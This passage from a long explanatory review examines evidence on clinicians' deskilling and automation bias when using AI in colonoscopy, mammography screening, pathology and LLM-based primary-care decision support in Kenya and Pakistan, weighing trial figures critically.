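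That is plausible, but the Norwegian data do not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on. Some may have largely ignored it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for longer. A Japanese hospital installed the software in half its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers tracked detection in both kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. After matching patients on recorded characteristics, they had 2,356 in each group. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

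This is the best evidence against deskilling over several years, but it comes from one hospital. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a favourable editorial in the same journal, points out that the research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

In their letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study had found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, with invasive cancers found at more than double the rate. They suggested that the AI's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial polyps at the expense of serious ones.

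Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and the cancers averaged about 20 mm across. The software mainly helps with small, subtle growths, so they thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching missed. This is reasonable, but the same unrecorded differences could also have affected their main result.

The figures in the reply weaken the letter's case further. The reply reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and gives the rates as 1.8% and 0.7%. But 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. The percentages for cancers and high-grade adenomas fit the counts only if they are shares of something other than patients, probably all the growths that doctors found (about 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it). In that case, finding many extra small polyps would lower the share of dangerous growths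 even if doctors missed none. The counts of high-grade adenomas were nearly equal, at 79 without AI and 72 with it. The counts of cancers still differ, but they total only 47.

### A controlled study in American hospitals

A study at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, had the control group that the Polish study lacked. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected VA sites that received the software with 97 that had to wait, using data from more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

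The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control sites. If the rate at the sites with the software would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, the software added 4.9 percentage points (4.2 + 0.7). A change in patients or practice across the whole VA would have affected both groups, so this is much stronger evidence that the software caused the increase than a comparison of two periods would be.

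Doctors improved whatever their earlier performance, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Among those who had started below the 40% benchmark, 55% reached it at sites with the software, compared with 20% at control sites. The VA then decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

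Dominitz and colleagues did not measure how well doctors performed with the software off, and they say its effects on deskilling and cancer are still undetermined. HMP Global Learning Network describes a separate conference paper in which 0.11% of patients in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% of earlier patients. This result is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the Polish study because it compares two periods.

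Suppose the software raises detection by 4.9 points when it is on, as in the VA, and having used it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. If doctors have it on in a share *p* of procedures, the average change in detection is 4.9*p* − 6(1 − *p*). The gains and losses cancel out when *p* is 6 ÷ 10.9, or about 55%. Detection rises by about 2.7 points at 80% use and falls by about the same amount at 30%.

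This is only an illustration, because it mixes two populations. The American patients were mostly men, and their doctors found adenomas about twice as often as the Polish doctors did. It also treats 4.9 points as the gain with the software on, but the VA researchers did not know when doctors had used it. Their figure averages all procedures at those sites, so it already includes any loss in the procedures without AI. If doctors used the software 80% of the time and lost 6 points otherwise, the gain with it on must have been about 7.6 points, and the break-even share drops to 44%.

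In a survey of 124 doctors at the VA sites, which GI & Hepatology News also describes, about three-quarters said they used the software in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. That is well above either break-even share. On the Polish figures alone, no amount of use would break even, because detection was below its earlier level even with the software on. The VA study is a better guide to the overall effect because it had a control group and far more patients. Its result indicates that, for hospitals that use AI routinely, any deskilling in the early months was smaller than the benefit. A hospital with the software in only one of its three examination rooms has less reason to be confident of this.

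### What people learn when AI helps

Randomised experiments outside medicine can compare people who used AI with people who did not, though most last less than an hour. In a trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

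Some engineers in the AI group did well. The seven who asked the assistant to explain concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But these groups were small, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so more capable people may simply have asked better questions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 participants in total. People practised fractions or reading comprehension, some with a chatbot that could supply answers and others without one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip. The results in the table exclude some participants, such as those who failed an attention check.

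| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not a significant difference) |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. It excluded people who could not solve at least three practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everybody before introducing the chatbot, and the gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

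Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they do not know whether the effect would last until the next day. They also paid participants the same amount however many problems they solved. That someone with nothing at stake may skip a fraction problem after losing a convenient helper is weak evidence about a doctor looking for cancer.

An experiment with real incentives to learn had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. AI saved them time on writing, and they spent some of it reading and searching. Their payment depended on their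 performance, whereas Anthropic had encouraged its engineers to work as fast as possible. That difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two trials, although the tasks and participants differed too.

How people used AI also mattered in this experiment. Most users mainly asked for explanations, and they learned more than students without AI. The 9% who had it do the work submitted better essays on the first day but had lost that advantage a week later. Price may also influence how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants improved less when AI help was cheap, though the statistical evidence was weak.

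None of these experiments, including the few months of colonoscopies, lasted long enough to show what years of reliance do to an established skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which is the kind of decay Bainbridge predicted.

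### Training doctors alongside AI

The experienced Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before the software existed. Future doctors may never learn to do it unaided, a problem called never-skilling. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* (Abdulnour, Gin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from mis-skilling, in which AI errors or bias reinforce incorrect behaviour. The paper cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a chatbot.

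Mis-skilling can do harm even when the system is off. *AI In Dental Education* (2026) gives the example of students who absorb a biased association between a diagnosis and a patient's race or gender, then repeat it in their own reasoning. In colonoscopy, a trainee whose software rarely marks flat growths might learn to overlook them. Because mis-skilled trainees feel confident, they have less reason to ask a colleague for help than trainees whom never-skilling has left unsure what to look for.

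There is little direct evidence of either effect in endoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. That counts against never-skilling, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. The inexperienced doctors in Norway had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, so their results do not show what happens to doctors who learn with it from the start.

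Software can also hide a gap in training. A trainee who depends on the boxes may have the same detection rate as one who does not, and a supervisor who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a warning in an editorial on the VA study that the device could become a crutch and conceal a lack of skill until somebody takes it away. Hospitals could detect such gaps by recording detection rates separately with the software on and off, and the Polish centres show that this is feasible.

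### Skills that doctors can afford to lose

Medicine has let skills lapse before. Since the 1990s surgeons have removed most gallbladders through small cuts, guided by a camera, and trainees now perform far fewer open operations than their teachers did. Few patients would want larger wounds and slower recoveries just to keep surgeons practised in open operations. The physician Samir Grover argues that some never-skilling, where trainees never learn a skill at all, is almost certain, because it is inefficient to insist on doing by hand what a safe, regulated system can do. He thinks the profession should decide which skills to give up and which to maintain at a basic level for safety.

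This is a good reply to anyone who treats every lost skill as a harm, but the gallbladder example shows its limit. Surgeons sometimes have to switch to an open operation because of heavy bleeding or scarring, so someone in the hospital must still be able to do one. Surgeons can at least tell when they need the old skill, because they can see the bleeding.

Endoscopists get no warning when the software misses an adenoma. The screen looks the same as it does for healthy bowel, so only the doctor can catch the omission. The VA study also found no improvement in detecting sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and can also become cancerous. Doctors therefore need to be able to spot growths unaided, even in a hospital where the software never breaks down. They could more safely let software judge how clean the bowel is, because it makes those scores more consistent and a colleague can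 check them later on the recording.

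## Breast screening when the AI is wrong, and a Swedish trial of 106,000 women

The colonoscopy studies mostly examine how doctors perform after the AI is switched off. Breast screening studies offer better evidence of what happens when doctors are using AI and it makes a mistake. Their results seem to conflict at first. In a laboratory experiment, radiologists who received wrong advice usually gave a wrong answer. In a randomised trial in Sweden, radiologists working with AI found more cancers with far fewer scan readings.

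### How radiologists read a screening mammogram

A screening mammogram normally consists of two X-ray views of each breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. The gain is small. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers found per 1,000 women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* explains that in Sweden, if either reader sees something abnormal, two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

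Reading screening mammograms is monotonous, and radiologists in the German programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Bainbridge doubted that people could stay alert during this kind of work. Interval cancers are those found after a normal screening result and before the next screening, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some grew after the mammogram, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% already showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier images.

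AI can help the reader of a mammogram by giving the whole examination a risk score or by marking where to look on the image. Some systems also suggest a category on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks and doctors use to decide what to do next. Of the three, a suggested category comes closest to giving the reader the answer.

### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

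In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table combines the study's results with group details from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

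| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist with five months' practice had some reason to defer to the AI. The very experienced group had less reason to defer, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

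The experiment exaggerates the damage, mainly because the researchers made 30% of the AI's suggestions wrong. The inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted in the same way, they would have got about 77% right. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step. No second radiologist checked the answers, and no patient's treatment depended on them. The radiologists also didn't read any mammograms without AI, so the experiment measures the difference between good and bad advice but not how far either moved them from their own judgement.

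None of this shows that radiologists would resist a wrong suggestion in a real clinic. Wrong suggestions are rarer there, but in the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were no better at catching failures when the software failed less often.

A French study gives a better reason for optimism. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either AI or a colleague. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from AI, and they corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading. The radiologists had been given a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes before they started, whereas those in Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions. This may explain much of the difference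 in results, though the studies also used different tasks and kinds of advice.

Reviewers were more suspicious when AI read first, but their final accuracy was still lower, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a person read first, because this AI raised more false alarms. Knowing that a system makes mistakes helps a reviewer less when the mistakes look convincing. The reviewers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over harmless masses.

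### Pathologists with and without a countdown

Researchers need to know what someone thought before receiving advice to tell whether it changed their mind. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded this in the pathology experiment they report in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Jovchevski and colleagues took their example of strong automation bias from the same experiment.

The 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images alone, then in the same 20 with AI two weeks later. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on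 the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

Experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI in 38 of the 560 estimates made with its help, or 7%. This probably understates how readily experts give in to bad advice, because the 560 include many estimates where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But nobody judged the images a second time without AI, and pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, so some of the 38 judgements might have changed anyway.

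Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive. There is firmer evidence that experts rely more on AI when hurried. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a hospital, the pressure comes from a backlog of samples, and experts may respond to that differently.

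The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But following the AI across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good, so the average improvement is of little help to a patient whose sample is close to that line.

### The trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in an ordinary screening programme, where its advice, good or bad, affected real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

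The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers had instructions to look at the images without the marks first. They could therefore form their own view of the details, but not of the overall risk, because they could see the score from the start.

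The AI's score distinguished well between women at high and low risk of cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues found cancer in 1 in 14 of those with a score of 10. For women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found.

The trial deliberately showed radiologists the AI's risk score. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe this as a way to introduce a "beneficial bias", meant to make radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall those with high ones. The aim was to match the AI's influence to the real risk rather than to eliminate that influence.

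*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes reading and detection figures from Hernström and colleagues and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Outcome | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
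|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence for AI, because the trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without it and excluded hardly anyone.

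The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate per woman screened was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it passed. Lång and colleagues say they chose this limit by weighing interval cancers against the reading work saved. A 20% increase would mean about 3.5 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Whether saving radiologists' time could justify that increase is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, though the researchers did at least publish theirs.

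The rise in sensitivity also needs careful reading. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors recorded 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were presumably cancers found early that would otherwise have surfaced at the next screening or later. Others might never have harmed the women, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Chance may also explain part of the difference.

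The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that most often leads to unnecessary treatment. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so its results don't show how many lives the earlier detection saves.

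### How both results can hold

Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong. MASAI measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. A calculation for 10,000 women shows how AI can mislead readers badly in some cases and still help overall. It starts from these figures:

- The women have 80 cancers, close to the 79 per 10,000 that doctors recorded in MASAI's AI group.
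- Without AI, two readers find 50 of them (5 in 8), as in MASAI's other group.
- The AI misses 20% of the cancers, or 16. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of 1,254 cancers, about 20% scored below 10.
- When the AI misses a cancer, readers are only a quarter as likely to find it as they would have been alone. This matches the fall in accuracy among the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.
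- When the AI flags a cancer, readers find 7 in 8 instead of 5 in 8.

The last figure is an assumption and does not come from any study. The example also assumes that the cancers the AI misses are no harder for people to see than the others, and that wrong advice would affect radiologists' detection of cancer in the same way it affected their choice of category.

Without the AI, readers would find 10 of the 16 cancers that it misses, but with its false reassurance they find 2.5, a loss of 7.5. They would find 40 of the 64 cancers that it flags without its help, and they find 56 with it, a gain of 16. Overall, readers find 8.5 more cancers with the AI. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

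| Cancers the AI misses | Lost through wrong advice | Gained through right advice | Net change per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | 18 | +14.25 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 16 | +8.5 |
| 30% | 11.25 | 14 | +2.75 |
| 40% | 15 | 12 | −3 |

The gains and losses cancel out at an error rate of about 35%. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than standard screening. The example is probably too pessimistic, since every reader in it is as suggestible as someone with five months' practice. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the readers reacted like the very experienced group in Dratsch's experiment, a 20% error rate would make them miss about 4.5 cancers instead of 7.5, and the net gain would be about 11.5.

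A simple count gives equal weight to each cancer lost and each cancer gained, but a health service may not. A woman whose cancer two unaided readers would have caught has a stronger complaint than a woman whose hard-to-see cancer everybody would have missed. Some of the cancers gained may also be harmless. At a 20% error rate, the benefit disappears if a lost cancer counts for more than about twice as much as a gained one, or if more than about half of the 16 gained would never have caused harm.

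The AI can also raise false alarms. In the Norwegian study, it gave a score of 10 to 9.1% of examinations with a negative result, which would be about 900 of the healthy women in the example. Recalling all of them would have produced six times as many false alarms as standard reading. In MASAI the number of false alarms barely changed, because radiologists dismissed most of the AI's warnings. The software ranked roughly 1% of examinations as most suspicious, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. The good result therefore depended on radiologists who were willing and able to overrule the software thousands of times.

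### What years of use might change

MASAI did not test whether radiologists keep that ability, because it never measured how well they read without AI after several years of using it. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they still did about half their sessions without AI. This practice protected their skills, and a hospital that uses AI for every mammogram would remove it.

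The same radiologists read scans for both groups, so using AI may also have weakened their performance in the comparison group, an objection Budzyń and colleagues made to colonoscopy trials. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives a rough check. With standard reading, detection was 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women and 4.6 among the remaining 13,000. With AI, it rose from 6.1 to 7.2. The fall without AI could easily be due to chance, since the later figure rests on only 59 cancers, but longer studies should check for it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection with AI rose because radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps trusting it more.

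Greater trust in the software is useful only while the software is reliable. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time, and say that any programme using AI needs to monitor the AI's performance. MASAI used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and a later version of the software could miss different cancers.

Fourteen of the 16 readers in MASAI had more than five years' experience, most of it presumably gained by reading without AI. Future radiologists may find it harder to get that experience. A programme that needs 44% fewer readings gives trainees fewer chances to practise, and most of the examinations they read alone would be ones the AI had already rated as low risk.

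Other designs keep more of the human judgement independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a case to the joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so it could add a warning without being able to reassure anyone into missing a cancer. But both radiologists still have to read every examination, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are in short supply.

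Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. They could still have two radiologists read a random share of examinations without AI. This would take back a little of the time saved, but it would keep radiologists in some practice and show whether unaided detection was falling.

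## Chatbot advice for clinicians in Kenya and Pakistan

The radiologists in Sweden were specialists, and without AI a second specialist would have read every scan. In Kenya, clinical officers provide most primary care. They have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship, and they treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no doctor to ask. Where doctors are this scarce, a clinician who refuses to use AI may have no better source of advice.

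Researchers in Kenya and Pakistan have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in nearly opposite roles. In Kenya, the model checked what a clinician had already written. In Pakistan, physicians could ask a model for a diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately put errors in some of its answers.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with technical help from OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, such as the symptoms or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to the model. An answer comes back in about three seconds, in one of three colours:

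- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, received about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The model flagged the heart rate in the record, but a person had to measure it and examine the boy with a stethoscope.

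Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. At first, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan, and they found it awkward to take it back.

### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 visits, leaving out those in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups. The software ran invisibly for clinicians without the tool, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received.

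A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which group a visit came from, or that the study was about AI. They scored each part of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI, first month | Fewer errors with AI, after coaching began | Visits needed to avoid one error, after coaching began |
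|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% | 14 |

These percentages are relative. After coaching began, they imply that graders found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49% with AI and 57% without. The graders were strict or inconsistent, since two physicians grading the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than by chance. This makes the absolute figures doubtful, but it should not have favoured either group.

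Penda began the coaching because clinicians were ignoring the alerts. At first, those with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. Penda had also fixed slow responses and unreliable pop-ups during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

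This ranking treats every red alert as correct, so clinicians who want to rank well have a reason to obey the wrong ones too. Green ticks can also mislead. The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours are informative, but clinicians who read green as an all-clear will make omission errors.

Korom and colleagues also found signs of learning. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but did not fall among those without it. If clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before an alert appeared, that is the opposite of deskilling. But the same model gave the advice and measured the improvement, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoided a red result. Nobody tested them without the tool, and ten weeks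 is too short to reveal never-skilling among officers who start their careers with it.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% gave no answer. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had not, so patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of care here. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

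### The trial of patients' outcomes

PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored a larger test of whether patients benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

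Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. But this is weak evidence of a benefit, because the reduction appears only after adjustment and is still not statistically significant.

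The trial could have detected a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice. Bilal Mateen of PATH told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The comparison may also have understated the AI's benefit, because Penda had offered an earlier version at all 16 clinics in 2024 and many of the clinicians working without AI had probably learned from it. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

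Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had access to AI. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often feverish patients received the right antibiotics or clinicians started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice in 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and in 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those involved advice rated safe and appropriate, or mostly so, because only 82 alerts did not get that rating. The main failure was therefore under-reliance. The trial had added no incentives to use the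 tool.

Clinicians can make too little use of good advice and still accept bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get the model's advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing after seeing it. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 cases, most often about medicines, and clinicians adopted all or part of it in 67. In 118 cases, the model's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the bad advice, but a good tool should reduce risks far more often than it leads clinicians to adopt potentially harmful advice.

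### Better notes without better care

Both Kenyan panels judged care from written records, and a model that writes well may improve the record more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a complete plan, then received a language model's feedback and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's plans from before and after the feedback without being told which was which.

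The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans.

Academic physicians who had only the written notes and test results also graded the plans for 59 patients. They thought the AI had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met those patients put the cut at 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, for which the AI recommended more treatment. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have known which patients would keep taking the pills.

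This is a good reason to give the improvements in Kenya less weight, but not to dismiss them. The Nigerian health workers were not treating the patients, and many of the patients had problems outside the workers' usual work. A clinician using AI Consult could act on an alert while the patient was still in the room, as Njeri did.

### Planted errors in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how incorrect chatbot advice affects physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians in this trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians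 in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Average over all six cases | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three cases (22 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include three cases in which the second group also had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Training did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but they still reached the right answer most of the time. The second group may have done worse on the cases with sound advice after noticing mistakes in the others. If so, the errors misled them less than the 62% estimate suggests.

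As in Dratsch's mammography experiment, bad advice was unrealistically common and no patient was at risk. Physicians also read the relevant facts in order in a written case, whereas in practice they have to find them. But a physician with a patient waiting may have less than the 12 minutes per case that the trial allowed.

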